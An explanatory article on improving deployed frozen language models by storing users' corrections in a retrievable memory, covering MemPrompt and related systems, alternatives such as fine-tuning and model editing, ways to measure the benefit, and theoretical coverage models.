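# Correcting deployed language models by storing and retrieving users' feedback

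## How a saved correction changes a later answer

Training a language model sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues any text it receives. After release, the developer usually leaves the weights unchanged until the next version, and a model in this state is called a *frozen model*. If a frozen model misinterprets a certain kind of question today, it will probably do the same tomorrow, however many users complain.

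One remedy changes the text the model receives and leaves its weights as they are. When a user says in plain words what went wrong, the software around the model saves that remark, a *correction*, in the *feedback memory*, a growing store outside the weights. When a similar query arrives, the software gives the model the saved correction along with the query. The practical questions are how much each correction improves later answers, and whether further training on the same corrections would improve them more.

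### One correction, from complaint to reuse

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) is an early system of this kind, built around OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. In the paper's opening example, a user asks what word is similar to "good". GPT-3 interprets this as a question about sound and answers "wood". The user explains that "similar to" means "with similar meaning".

The system now writes a key-value pair to the feedback memory. The key, which later searches will look for, is the question the model got wrong, and the value is the user's explanation. The pair doesn't contain the right answer because nobody has supplied one.

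Later the same user, or a different one, asks for a word similar to "surprised". A *retriever* looks for the stored question closest to the new one. It converts each question into a vector (a list of numbers) in such a way that questions with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions, and then it compares directions by their cosine:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Identical directions score 1. A *gate* then decides whether the closest match is close enough to use. For the word tasks Madaan and colleagues set the bar at 0.9. Below that, the question goes to the model unchanged. Above it, the system attaches the old explanation, so the question reaches GPT-3 in roughly this form:

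> What word is similar to < surprised > ? | clarification: "similar to" means "with similar meaning"

A fixed list of solved examples comes before this line. Some include a clarification and an answer that follows it, and from these GPT-3 learns to treat the words after "clarification" as an instruction. The model answers that the synonym of "surprised" is "amazed".

This method assumes that a frozen model makes similar errors on similar inputs, so a correction to one input will also apply to others like it. The questions about "good" and "surprised" are easy to match because they share most of their words. Other similar inputs are harder to match. Someone filing a false time sheet and someone at a party telling their parents that they are studying are both lying to authority, but the two descriptions have almost no words in common. For cases like these, Madaan and colleagues trained a second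 model to guess the correction from the query alone. The retriever then searched for the stored correction closest to the guess.

A similarity score is also a fairly crude way to decide whether a correction applies, because two queries can be similar when only one contains the error. *MIRA* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from systems that translate questions into SQL, the language of databases. A past correction made three repairs: it required that a customer had placed an order, removed duplicate customers and kept only active ones. The new query's only error is duplicates, so applying the whole correction would remove customers who belong in the answer. MIRA therefore stores each repair separately and checks the current query against the database for signs of the relevant error before using a repair.

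A long-lived memory also needs other operations, such as revising or deleting a correction. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on systems with persistent memory and found that researchers concentrate more on accumulating and retrieving records than on governing or undoing them.

The basic idea is much older than language models. Riesbeck (1981), in *Failure-Driven Reminding for Incremental Learning*, described a story-understanding program that attached each failure and its correction to the rule that had failed, without changing the rule. When the rule failed again, the program retrieved the earlier exceptions, and it rewrote the rule only once it could find a class that the exceptions belonged to. Roger Schank developed the same theme of reminding in his book *Dynamic Memory*. Hammond (1986), in *CHEF*, applied reminding to planning from past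 cases. The planner indexed its failures by the features of a situation that predict them, so that it could anticipate problems. MemPrompt is closer to Hammond's planner because it looks up the old failure before answering, while Riesbeck's program retrieved earlier failures only after failing again.

### What a correction can be about

The correction in the example above concerns the user's *intent*, since GPT-3 could produce synonyms but had misread the request. Other corrections concern *fact* and supply information that the model lacks or has wrong. Users tend to mix factual corrections with guidelines on style and structure in one comment. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (2026) presents FLARE, a system that uses a language model to separate the two and puts the factual corrections into a knowledge base.

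A correction can also point to a *flaw in the output*. *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) uses a frozen model that writes step-by-step plans for everyday goals. For the goal of seeing an alligator, the model's plan allowed driving to the zoo and getting in the car to happen in either order. The user's correction was "Get in a car before driving". A separate corrector model, trained on 843 examples, turned that correction into a specific edit of the plan. The corrector uses the saved text after the frozen model has written its draft, and the method works only if that draft is nearly right.

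Finally, some corrections state a standing *rule* for future behaviour. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs, and gives the example "clean temporary files before finishing". Such a rule needs a scope, since a user may want it in one project but not in another.

These categories overlap ("Get in a car before driving" is both a rule and a repair), and how general a correction is probably matters more for reuse than its category. "Swap steps three and four" fixes one plan, while "Get in a car before driving" fixes any plan with the same confusion. To get general corrections, Tandon and colleagues asked their paid annotators how they would explain the error to a five-year-old.

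Users who correct a model don't always say what they wanted. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) distinguishes feedback that supplies the fix ("No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday") from feedback that only points out the error ("That is incorrect"). In *LiveAsset*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted 331 corrective or clarifying messages in real coding dialogues, of which 135 (about 41%) pointed to a problem without stating the desired result. Their system tries to infer that result from the complaint and the agent's work before and after the revision that followed.

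Users can correct a misunderstanding without knowing the right answer. MemPrompt has GPT-3 generate its interpretation of the task along with each answer, as in "the homophone of good is: wood". A user who wants a synonym for "good" but can't think of one can still see that "homophone" is wrong. Madaan and colleagues argue that requiring users to supply the right answer would defeat the system's purpose, since a user who had the answer would hardly need to ask. The interpretation can be wrong when the answer is right, or the reverse, although the researchers found this rare on their tasks. The method also works less well for facts, because a user has to know the right date to replace a wrong one.

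Users may also notice an error and say nothing. The *clarification probability* is the chance that a user gives feedback after the model errs. Many experiments use a *simulated user*, a program or second model that stands in for the person, which lets researchers choose this probability.

### Other ways to use the same feedback

*Fine-tuning* turns the corrections into training examples and resumes training, so that the weights change. Full fine-tuning can alter all of them. A cheaper and very common variant, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition. For a weight matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns, the adapted matrix is

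W = W₀ + α̃BA

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, r is far smaller than m or n, and α̃ is a scaling factor. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 8, that means 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. The price of the small size is some learning capacity. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that LoRA tends to "learn less but forget less", and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) likewise reports that adapted models stay closer to their original knowledge, while full fine-tuning fits the new data more tightly. With either variant, users see no benefit until a training run has finished. After that the model needs no retriever and no extra text in the prompt.

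*Model editing* also changes weights, but targets one fact or behaviour. The editor picks a prompt such as "The president of the United States is", chooses the continuation it should have, and computes a change to the weights that produces it. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) lists the field's three standard scores: success on the edited prompt, generality to paraphrases of it, and locality, meaning that answers to unrelated prompts stay the same. Crude methods fail on locality. In a test in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning on 1,024 facts scored above 99% on those facts and at least 83% on paraphrases, but only 10% or 53% on locality, depending on the scoring method.

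The simplest alternative is to drop the retriever and *put all past feedback in the prompt*. Madaan and colleagues tried this with GPT-3, but its prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), so they included only as much recent feedback as fitted. Recent models accept a million tokens or more, so the main constraint is now cost. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared retrieving extracted facts from a memory with sending the entire conversation history to GPT-5-mini. Sending the full history scored 33 to 35 percentage points higher on two tests of recall and 7 points higher on a third. With histories of about 100,000 tokens, the memory became cheaper after roughly ten queries. Corrections alone are much shorter than whole conversations, though. A thousand one-sentence remarks might come to 20,000 or 30,000 tokens, so a single user's entire feedback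 memory may fit in the prompt.

Some evidence suggests that selecting only the relevant rules matters little when few rules are saved. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on coding tasks with 29 checks of whether the agent followed a user's known preferences. The agents passed 31.6% of the checks without any saved rules, 55.0% with every rule in the prompt, and 54.0% with only the relevant rules. Selection therefore gained nothing here, and, more worryingly, the agents still failed about 45% of the checks when the right rule was in the prompt. What else goes into the prompt can matter a great deal. In *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a test of questions about building designs, an agent that saw all earlier user messages answered 83.2% correctly. Accuracy fell to 44.1% when the prompt also included the assistant's earlier answers, which is a reason to store the user's remark without the model's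 mistake.

### How to measure the benefit

The least demanding measure is *recurrence of the same error*, which is whether the model repeats its mistake when the query comes back. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) counts a repeat only if the agent's earlier experience made it avoidable. Recurrence needs a baseline, because a model's answers vary from run to run and may be right by chance. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents wrote themselves a lesson after repairing a mistake, and 76.9% of the repairs still held at the next encounter with the task. For an agent that retried without storing anything, 52.4% held, so the lessons account for at most the 24.5-point difference.

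*Error on new but related queries* is the harder and more useful test, because it shows whether the system has learned something general or only memorised an answer. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) tested this by simulating corrections on 299 questions about clinical trials and measuring accuracy on 1,201 others. The accuracy of individual values rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. Some of those values might have appeared in the corrections, so the researchers repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials. On the other half, accuracy still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%.

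Such gains are limited by *coverage*, the share of future errors for which a relevant correction is already in the memory. Errors that never recur in any form limit coverage. In *DeepEdu-F* (2026), an agent failed 142 of 500 tasks, and 115 of those failures resembled at least one later failure, as measured by the similarity of their error descriptions. The other 27 had no later match, so correcting them would not have prevented any later failures in that run.

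A correction can also cause a *collateral error*, in which an answer that was right becomes wrong. This is the feedback memory's counterpart to poor locality in model editing. Across 1,785 database queries, MIRA repaired 261 wrong ones and broke 18 right ones, a net gain of 13.6 percentage points ((261 − 18) / 1,785). Reporting only the repairs can make the worse method rank higher. *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026) compares a LoRA adapter, which fixed 83.3% of a set of errors, with a small trained module on top of a frozen model, which fixed 53.3%. The adapter lowered scores on other abilities by 17 to 75 points, while the module did no measurable harm. On these numbers most people would probably choose the module, although each result comes from a single run.

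*Return per correction* puts the benefit in proportion to the users' effort. If e₀ is the error rate on new queries with an empty memory and eₙ the rate with n corrections stored, it is

(e₀ − eₙ) / n

In the clinical study, the error rate on values fell by 8.0 points after feedback on 299 questions, or about 0.027 points per corrected question. The system condensed that feedback into 24 small programs for deriving values, and these produced the gain, at a third of a point per program. The per-question figure is the one to use for comparisons with fine-tuning, because it is based on the feedback people had to supply.

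Many published learning curves don't show how much each correction improves accuracy. They plot accuracy against the number of queries, but a query produces a correction only when the model errs and the user comments on the error, so the number of corrections per query changes over time. Suppose a model errs on 40% of its first hundred queries and users comment on half of the errors, producing 20 corrections. If the error rate then drops to 10%, the second hundred queries produce only 5 corrections. If those lower the error rate to 8%, the improvement per hundred queries has fallen from 30 points to 2, a factor of 15. The improvement per correction has fallen from 1.5 points to 0.4, a factor of less than 4. A higher clarification probability (the chance that a user comments on an error) would also make accuracy rise faster per query, even if each correction improved accuracy by the same amount.

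Zhou and colleagues freeze the memory after a learning phase, then test the agent on new tasks without further corrections. Repeating that test at several memory sizes would show directly how error changes with the number of saved corrections.

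## What theory predicts about errors removed per correction

Testing a memory at several sizes would give a curve of error against stored corrections, and fairly simple arithmetic predicts its shape. The coverage model below is an original illustration, not a published result, though its central sum also appears in general work on learning curves.

### A model of coverage

Suppose that every query belongs to one of many types, and that one correction fixes all the queries of its type and no others. Type i makes up a share pᵢ of the queries, and the frozen model gets it wrong with probability eᵢ. After an error, the user gives feedback with probability c, the clarification probability. Each query therefore has a chance c·eᵢ·pᵢ of adding a correction for type i, and the chance that none has arrived after n queries is

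(1 − c·eᵢ·pᵢ)ⁿ

A stored correction also has to work. The retriever finds it with probability r, and the model then uses it properly with probability u. The expected error rate after n queries is

E(n) = Σᵢ pᵢ·eᵢ·[1 − r·u·(1 − (1 − c·eᵢ·pᵢ)ⁿ)] + H(n)

where H(n) is the rate of collateral errors, which can stay at zero for the moment.

In an extreme case, the model always errs without help (e = 1), users comment on half of the errors (c = 0.5) and every stored correction works. After 100 queries, the uncovered share is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, if there are ten equally common types of error, and 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, if there are a thousand. The two cases differ only in the variety of the errors, but each correction removes 10 percentage points of error in the first and 0.1 in the second. The second memory therefore reduces error far less, even though it holds about 49 corrections and the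 first holds only about 10.

In *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, Novikov (2026) derives the same kind of sum for learners in general, from telegraph operators to neural networks. The level of learning is the probability that the next situation is one the learner has mastered and not forgotten. If K situations are equally common and one encounter is enough to master each, the level after t trials is roughly 1 − e^(−t/K).

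Now let r·u = 0.8. With ten types, the error rate is 20.5% after 100 queries and never falls below 20%. With a thousand types, it is 96% after 100 queries and 20.5% after 10,000, and it approaches the same 20% limit. In general, a share 1 − r·u of the original errors remains, however many corrections users supply. Even 0.8 may be too high. In the coding test by Zhou and colleagues, putting every saved rule in the prompt made retrieval unnecessary but removed only about a third of the failures.

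This floor holds if retrieval fails at random. If a retriever always misses one phrasing, a second correction in that phrasing would lower it. Forgetting produces a separate floor. In Novikov's model, a learner masters a situation with probability w when it comes up and forgets it with probability v, so the share of situations mastered levels off at w/(w + v). A memory that gains a missing correction on half of the relevant occasions and loses a stored one on 5% of them would level off at about 91% coverage, even with a perfect retriever.

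Collateral errors can make the curve turn upwards. Suppose each stored correction spoils a small share a of the answers that the frozen model would have got right. If the model starts with an error rate of E₀, one more correction for type i removes r·u·pᵢ·eᵢ from the error rate and adds about a·(1 − E₀). With E₀ = 0.2, r·u = 0.8 and a = 1 in 10,000, the two amounts are equal when pᵢ·eᵢ is also 1 in 10,000. A correction for any rarer error adds more errors than it removes on average, so past some point adding corrections makes the system worse.

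Broader corrections increase both the benefit and the harm, because they cover more queries and also match more queries where they don't belong. Ai (2026), in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*, conjectures that abstract rules should work better than verbatim records on repetitive work and worse on varied work. Ai also conjectures that a correction should start with the narrowest scope that explains it and widen only after repeated, independent evidence. The paper doesn't test either conjecture experimentally, but the arithmetic above makes both plausible.

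### Common errors and rare ones

Error types are unlikely to be equally common. A few probably recur every day, while a great many turn up once a year. A standard description of such a long tail is a power law, in which the i-th commonest type has pᵢ proportional to i^(−s), with s above 1. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) works out what happens when a memory stores the K commonest types and always finds them. The uncovered share is the sum of everything further down the list, which an integral approximates:

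Σ (i > K) pᵢ ∝ ∫ (K to ∞) x^(−s) dx = K^(−(s−1)) / (s − 1)

So uncovered demand falls in proportion to K^(−(s−1)). The value of s makes an enormous difference, as some sample figures show:

| s | Uncovered with 10 corrections | With 100 | With 1,000 | Growth in memory that halves the uncovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 24% | 7.6% | 2.4% | 4 times |
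| 1.1 | 75% | 60% | 47% | about 1,000 times |

Users don't supply corrections in order of importance, of course. They comment on errors as these come up. With e = 1, the memory after n queries contains mostly those types for which c·n·pᵢ is above 1, which are roughly the (c·n)^(1/s) commonest. Putting that number in place of K gives an uncovered share proportional to

(c·n)^(−(s−1)/s)

For s = 1.5, halving the uncovered share takes eight times as many queries but only four times as many corrections. Besides the shrinking supply of errors to comment on, this is a second reason why plots against queries look different from plots against corrections. Halving c doubles the queries needed, but not the corrections.

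Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) gives the same exponent for a learner that only memorises what it has seen. The power law fitted reasonably well, though not perfectly, on the word frequencies of a real book. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) also finds this exponent for deep networks that learn to classify sequences from artificial grammars, when the grammars' rules follow a power law. Those networks can't deduce the rare rules from the common ones and need more data to learn them, so training the weights doesn't necessarily solve the problem of rare cases.

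It follows that the shape of a learning curve is poor evidence about the system that produced it. Novikov makes this argument at length: an exponential curve mostly reflects an environment of equally common situations, and a power-law curve mostly reflects one with many rare situations. If an experiment with a simulated user samples a handful of error types evenly, errors should fall fast with almost any working memory. The same memory could look hopeless on a long tail. (Novikov's model leaves out transfer between situations, as well as interference and generalisation, so it can't describe a correction that helps with several types.)

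### A proposed scaling law for memory

Storage is only one of the things a memory can run short of. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes a law with four resources: the experience collected so far (E), the capacity to store it (B), the amount of text the model may read per query (R), and the computation spent on writing and maintaining records (U). With each measured relative to some reference amount, the proposal is

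ε − ε∞ ≈ the largest of a_E·E^(−α_E), a_B·B^(−α_B), a_R·R^(−α_R) and a_U·U^(−α_U)

Here ε is the lowest error that any memory policy of a given kind can achieve, and ε∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited resources. The scarcest resource determines the error rate. Adding corrections lowers the error until another resource, such as the reading budget, becomes the bottleneck. The error then levels off and falls again only if that budget grows.

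The long-tail derivation gives one of the exponents, α_B = s − 1, assuming that each query needs exactly one stored item and the retriever always finds it. The paper also gives a lower bound on the storage needed for n unrelated yes-or-no facts. Keeping the average error below δ requires at least n·[1 − h(δ)] bits, where h is the binary entropy function. For an error of 10%, the minimum is about 0.53 bits per fact, so the storage needed grows in proportion to the number of facts, while corrections that share a rule can need much less.

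The data on these predictions come from four experiments, all with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Two of them varied how much conversation history the system stored and how much it read per question. On LoCoMo, a set of 1,540 questions about ten long dialogues, raising the reading budget from 512 to 2,048 tokens improved the score by 0.9 points when the system kept an eighth of the history and by 3.8 points when it kept all of it. On 100 samples from LongMemEval, a similar test, the same increase raised accuracy from 35% to 44% with the full history. These results support the idea that storing more and reading more each increase the benefit of the other.

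The third experiment compared ways of reading a memory on 180 LoCoMo questions. Searching for relevant records cut the text read from 730 tokens to 226, and summarising them first cut it to 44 but more than doubled the response time. All three methods scored below 5% on word overlap with the reference answers, so the comparison is more informative about text length and response time than about answer quality.

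The fourth is the closest to a feedback memory in use, and there the memory eventually lowered scores. The researchers gave a system the same 50 IdeaBench questions at several points while it accumulated training dialogues. Compared with a system whose memory they had reset, it scored 7.1 points higher after 64 dialogues, 10.4 lower after 128 and 13.9 lower after 256. The memory had not run out of space, since it contained under 3,900 tokens and had room for 8,192. Periodically merging records halved the memory's size, but the system still did worse than with no memory. In the coverage model, this would be a large H(n). The proposed law has no such term for an external memory, because it describes the best achievable policy, which could always ignore a harmful record. That also makes the law hard to refute, since a defender can blame any bad result on the policy.

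None of the four experiments stored users' corrections and counted the errors that each one removed, and none estimated the exponents. The paper's curves of joint scaling, growing demand, recovery after change, the economics of reuse and interference in weights only illustrate what the law would look like if it were true. The researchers drew them from formulas with constants they picked, such as 0.55 and 0.75 for two of the exponents.

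### Reading examples or training on them

A more developed theory compares the prompt and the weights directly. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, measure both by the bits they save on new queries. A saving of one bit means that the model gives twice as much probability to the right outcome. For either route, they prove that

average saving = information stored about the query + prior repair − decoding loss

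*Prior repair* is an improvement in the model's general expectations, such as learning what format the answers take. Even examples that contain nothing about the query can provide it. *Decoding loss* is information in the model's input or weights that it fails to use well. The proof assumes that each memory depends only on its own data and on independent randomness. The comparisons also assume that the examples and the new query are drawn independently from the same task.

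Suppose a system reads only the latest W examples, because no more fit in the prompt. Once the user has supplied W examples, the system's average saving stops growing. Fine-tuning can learn from every example the user supplies, so it is certain to do better once its saving exceeds the most that any W examples in the prompt could provide. If all the examples fit in the prompt, fine-tuning's saving can exceed the prompt's by at most the decoding loss. If the trained part of the model has too little capacity to match the prompt's saving, more data cannot make fine-tuning catch up.

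Chlon and Huang tested this on a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that they had trained to solve small regression problems from examples. When the examples fitted in the prompt, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the model worse. Fine-tuning tied with the prompt at eight times the prompt's capacity and first beat it at sixteen times (128 examples against 8, and 256 against 16). With 1,024 examples, fine-tuning saved 10.7 of a possible 11.5 bits, while the 16-example prompt had levelled off at around 7. Adapters that could store only 2 or 4 bits did worse than that prompt at every size, as the theory required.

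The results for language were less tidy. GPT-2 (a 2019 model with 124 million parameters) predicted Shakespeare better after fine-tuning on passages than with them in its prompt, by 0.16 bits per token with one passage and 1.28 with 256. Fine-tuning was better at every number of passages tested, including four, which fitted easily in the prompt. The test passages were independent of the earlier ones, so this advantage was prior repair, meaning that training adapted GPT-2 to Shakespeare better than reading did. When the task was to continue a particular 512-token passage, putting the passage in the prompt worked better than one or four rounds of training on it, but worse than sixteen. Newer models use their prompts far better than GPT-2, so the crossover points probably don't carry over. Still, the need for repeated training on the same text suggests that fine-tuning once on each correction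 may not be enough.

The same paper shows how to obtain a learning curve without a separate test set. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the average error on the next example after m earlier ones equals the error on a new query after m examples. For GPT-2, the two agreed within sampling error. Fine-tuning on n examples beats a prompt with N examples when the fine-tuning curve at n is lower than the prompt's curve at N. Comparing total error over the whole stream can give the wrong answer because the curves may cross. Users' corrections break the exchangeability assumption. A correction appears only after an error, and the errors change as the memory grows, so the next correction is not a typical query. Applying the method would require scoring all queries, including those on which users gave no feedback.

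Finally, Chlon and Huang prove a storage bound. Let D be the examples, S any fixed replacement for them (such as fine-tuned weights), and Y the answers that the model gives to a set of queries with D in the prompt. Then

total mismatch between the two sets of answers ≥ I(Y; D) − I(D; S)

where I(·;·) is the information that one thing carries about another, in bits. In a test with four facts, each with eight possible values, the prompt held 12 bits but only 5.14 of them affected GPT-2's answers. Any replacement must store about that much to imitate the prompt. For corrections this bound is rarely a serious obstacle. Even the small adapter in the earlier LoRA example, with 65,536 numbers at 16 bits each, has room for about a million bits. A thousand corrections with 100 bits of new information apiece would need a tenth of that.

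### When fine-tuning should overtake a memory

The sixteen-fold figure does not predict how a feedback memory will perform, because Chlon and Huang's prompt keeps only the most recent examples, while a feedback memory keeps everything and searches for what is relevant. Each example in the regression task also gives only a little information about one hidden rule, so dropping any of them loses something. In the opening example, by contrast, the single correction about "similar to" contains everything the next query needs. Fine-tuning has the advantage when a good answer depends on more corrections than the retriever can put in the prompt.

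It should also win when the model can't work out the general rule from the examples it is shown. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, analyse a task in which the answer depends on a pair of concepts. With k concepts there are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose that the memory stores worked examples for n of them, and that the frozen model gets at most a share ᾱ of the other pairs right, whatever examples it sees. Its accuracy is then at most

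n/N + (1 − n/N)·ᾱ

which is the coverage model again, with an error rate of 1 − ᾱ on uncovered pairs. For 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If ᾱ is 0.6 and the target is 90% accuracy, the memory needs at least 3,713 examples. A suitable trained learner needs a number that depends on the complexity of the rule and not on the number of pairs, so for a simple rule it can be far smaller.

The weak point is ᾱ, because the advantage of training disappears if the model can infer the rule well enough to reach 90% on unseen pairs. Corrections in plain words often state the rule outright, which a list of worked examples does not. Xu and colleagues accept that a written rule in the prompt can generalise perfectly, so their theorem is best read as a case against storing only past answers. It would apply to corrections mainly where users fix individual outputs without explaining why, or where the rule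 is hard to put into words (a house style, perhaps). The paper reports no experiment that tests the predicted gap on a current model.

Fine-tuning might also help when u is low. If the right correction is in the prompt and the model doesn't follow it, adding more corrections won't help, but training the model to follow them might.

### When interference should prevent it

Whatever fine-tuning gains in these ways, it can lose again by damaging other answers. Extending the coverage model gives a rough condition. Let k be the memory's coverage, g the share of the original errors that fine-tuning removes, and F the rate of new errors that it causes. Fine-tuning comes out ahead only if

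F − H < (g − r·u·k)·E₀

Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, and fine-tuning would remove 90% of those errors while the memory would remove 60%. Fine-tuning then lowers the error rate by 6 percentage points more than the memory does, before counting any correct answers that either method makes wrong. If fine-tuning introduces over 6 percentage points more new errors than the memory, the memory leaves fewer errors overall. This margin shrinks as the original error rate falls, so interference should matter most for models that are already good.

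The source of the damage is that all updates share the same weights. Let g_D be the direction in which a small change to the weights most improves predictions on the training data, and g_Q the direction that would most improve the prediction for some other query. In the simplest form of training, Chlon and Huang show, each bit saved on the training data saves

(g_Q · g_D) / (g_D · g_D)

bits on the other query. If the two directions are at right angles, training on the correction does nothing for that query. A negative ratio means that the correction makes it worse. So a batch of corrections that pull in different directions, such as two users' conflicting preferences, is a poor candidate for a single shared update.

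The scaling law in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* includes an interference term for weights. The term depends on a load ratio, which is the information to be retained divided by what the trainable parameters can store (about 2 bits each, by one estimate). Interference is negligible until the ratio passes a critical value, after which new updates start to overwrite old ones.

Published limits on model editing fit the general idea, but fit the load ratio less well. ROME, an early method that edits one fact at a time, degrades models after roughly 100 to 1,000 edits. Its successor, MEMIT, caused catastrophic forgetting in a 6-billion-parameter model after about 1,400 sequential edits, yet it could write 10,000 facts into the same model in one batch. At 2 bits per parameter, that model could hold about 12 billion bits. Even at a generous 1,000 bits per edit, 1,400 edits would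 use only about 0.01% of that capacity, so the failure came from how the edits were made rather than from a lack of space. The paper allows for this by letting the critical load vary with the method, but then someone has to measure that load for each method before the law can predict anything.

Keeping the new weights separate helps. WISE, which writes edits to a side memory, still worked after 3,000 sequential edits. LoRA's small size gives only limited protection against forgetting. In one study that the paper cites, forgetting grew as a power law with the number of trained parameters and update steps, and neither stopping early nor training fewer parameters avoided it.

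Theory therefore favours the memory for corrections that arrive one by one, conflict with each other or soon go out of date. Fine-tuning is most likely to do well with a large batch of stable corrections that share a rule, particularly if the training also checks that the model keeps its old answers. Direct comparisons are needed to find out how large the batch must be, because none of these theories supplies the constants.

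## Experiments on clarifying what the user meant

Some of the earliest measurements to compare with this arithmetic come from MemPrompt, the system in the opening example. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment*, using the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which often misread quite simple requests. A current model would almost certainly understand most of their questions unaided, so the scores are outdated. They remain useful because the researchers tried the same method both on tasks where a few misunderstandings keep recurring and on tasks where every situation is different.

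### The set-up

No human users took part. A simulated user asked one question after another and, when GPT-3 misunderstood, supplied a ready-made clarification with a fixed probability. This clarification probability was 1 or 0.5 for lexical questions, and the researchers also tried 0.15 for ethical ones. They used four groups of tasks:

- Lexical questions ask for a synonym, an antonym, a homophone, a definition or an example sentence.
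- Word scrambles ask for the original word behind a reversed one ("yppup" for "puppy"), a rotated one, one with stray symbols in it, or either of two kinds of anagram.
- Ethical questions describe a situation and ask whether the behaviour is good, okay or bad. In one group, the feedback names a category.
- In the other ethical group, the feedback is a free-form sentence, and the situations are longer and more ambiguous.

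For the lexical questions, GPT-3 learned to state its interpretation from ten solved examples at the top of the prompt, two for each task. Five include a clearly worded question and an answer that names the task, such as "the synonym for surrogate is substitute". The other five include a vaguely worded question and a clarification, such as "when I ask for like, I want a synonym".

Retrieval was easier than you might expect from the opening example. In a sample log that Madaan and colleagues published with their code, the program removes the word in question before searching, so "what has a < sonny > like ring to it?" becomes "what has a like ring to it". Any later question with the same phrasing then matches exactly, even if it is about a different word. The gate was only the similarity threshold described earlier, and the researchers left a more principled one to future work. The crude gate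 seems to have been enough for these questions, since they found retrieved feedback effective 97% of the time.

They compared this system with GPT-3 using the same fixed examples but no memory, and with the *growing prompt*, which filled GPT-3's 2,048-token prompt with recent feedback.

### Results on words

Each score below is the share of questions on which GPT-3 named the intended task, over a run of 300 questions per group.

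| Task | No memory | Growing prompt | Retrieved feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Antonym | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Homophone | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Example sentence | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Definition | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| **All lexical** | **0.37** | **0.80** | **0.98** |
| Anagram, one letter fixed at each end | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Anagram, two letters fixed at each end | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
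| Rotated word | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Stray symbols | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Reversed word | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| **All scrambles** | **0.77** | **0.91** | **0.90** |

On the lexical questions, retrieval removed about 97% of the misunderstandings. It could do so within 300 questions because there was very little to learn. The researchers wrote 15 question templates, three phrasings for each of the five tasks, and the right clarification depends only on the phrasing. If all 15 are equally common, the chance that a given phrasing hasn't come up after 50 questions is (14/15)⁵⁰, or about 3%. With a clarification probability of 0.5, it takes about 100 questions to reach the same coverage for a phrasing that GPT-3 always misreads. The early plateau is more likely a sign that the test had run out of new misunderstandings, although Madaan and colleagues take it as a sign that the method can continue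 to improve.

They don't report how many corrections the memory held, but 15 would cover every phrasing, since the lookup ignores the target word. At least ten of the 15 phrasings must have caused trouble, because GPT-3 misread 63% of questions without a memory (again assuming the phrasings are equally common). But if the score of 0.98 is the average over the whole run, GPT-3 misread only about 6 questions with the memory, and the user can't have corrected more than that, which seems too few. Either some corrections worked for several phrasings, or 0.98 describes the later part of the run.

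With between 6 and 15 corrections, the gain per correction is 4 to 10 percentage points, over a hundred times the gain in the study of clinicians' questions. Most of that gap is probably due to the tests, because the lexical questions initially produced far more errors, of far fewer kinds.

The growing prompt's score of 0.80 is harder to explain, and its prompts cost about three times as much. For most of the run, GPT-3 probably had all the feedback in its prompt but failed to apply the relevant line. A score of 0.80 means about 60 misread questions. If each added entry was as long as the solved examples, at 30 to 40 tokens, 60 of them would only just fill the prompt, so lack of space would have pushed out little or no old feedback.

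GPT-3's use of the fixed examples suggests the same weakness. They include a clarification that "like" asks for a synonym, yet without a memory GPT-3 answered "What is like confine?" with a supposed homophone, "confined". It needed the clarification right beside the question. Newer models are much better at picking out the relevant line, which may be why selecting rules didn't improve results in the coding test by Zhou and colleagues.

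The word-scrambling tasks left less room for improvement, because GPT-3 named the task correctly 77% of the time without help. Madaan and colleagues explain that the scrambling instructions are less ambiguous than the lexical questions. Nearly four-fifths of GPT-3's errors came from two tasks, reversed words and the anagrams with two letters fixed at each end. The memory helped a lot on those two tasks but hardly at all on the others. If 0.90 is an average over the run, the user corrected at most 30 questions, and each correction added at least 0.4 points on average.

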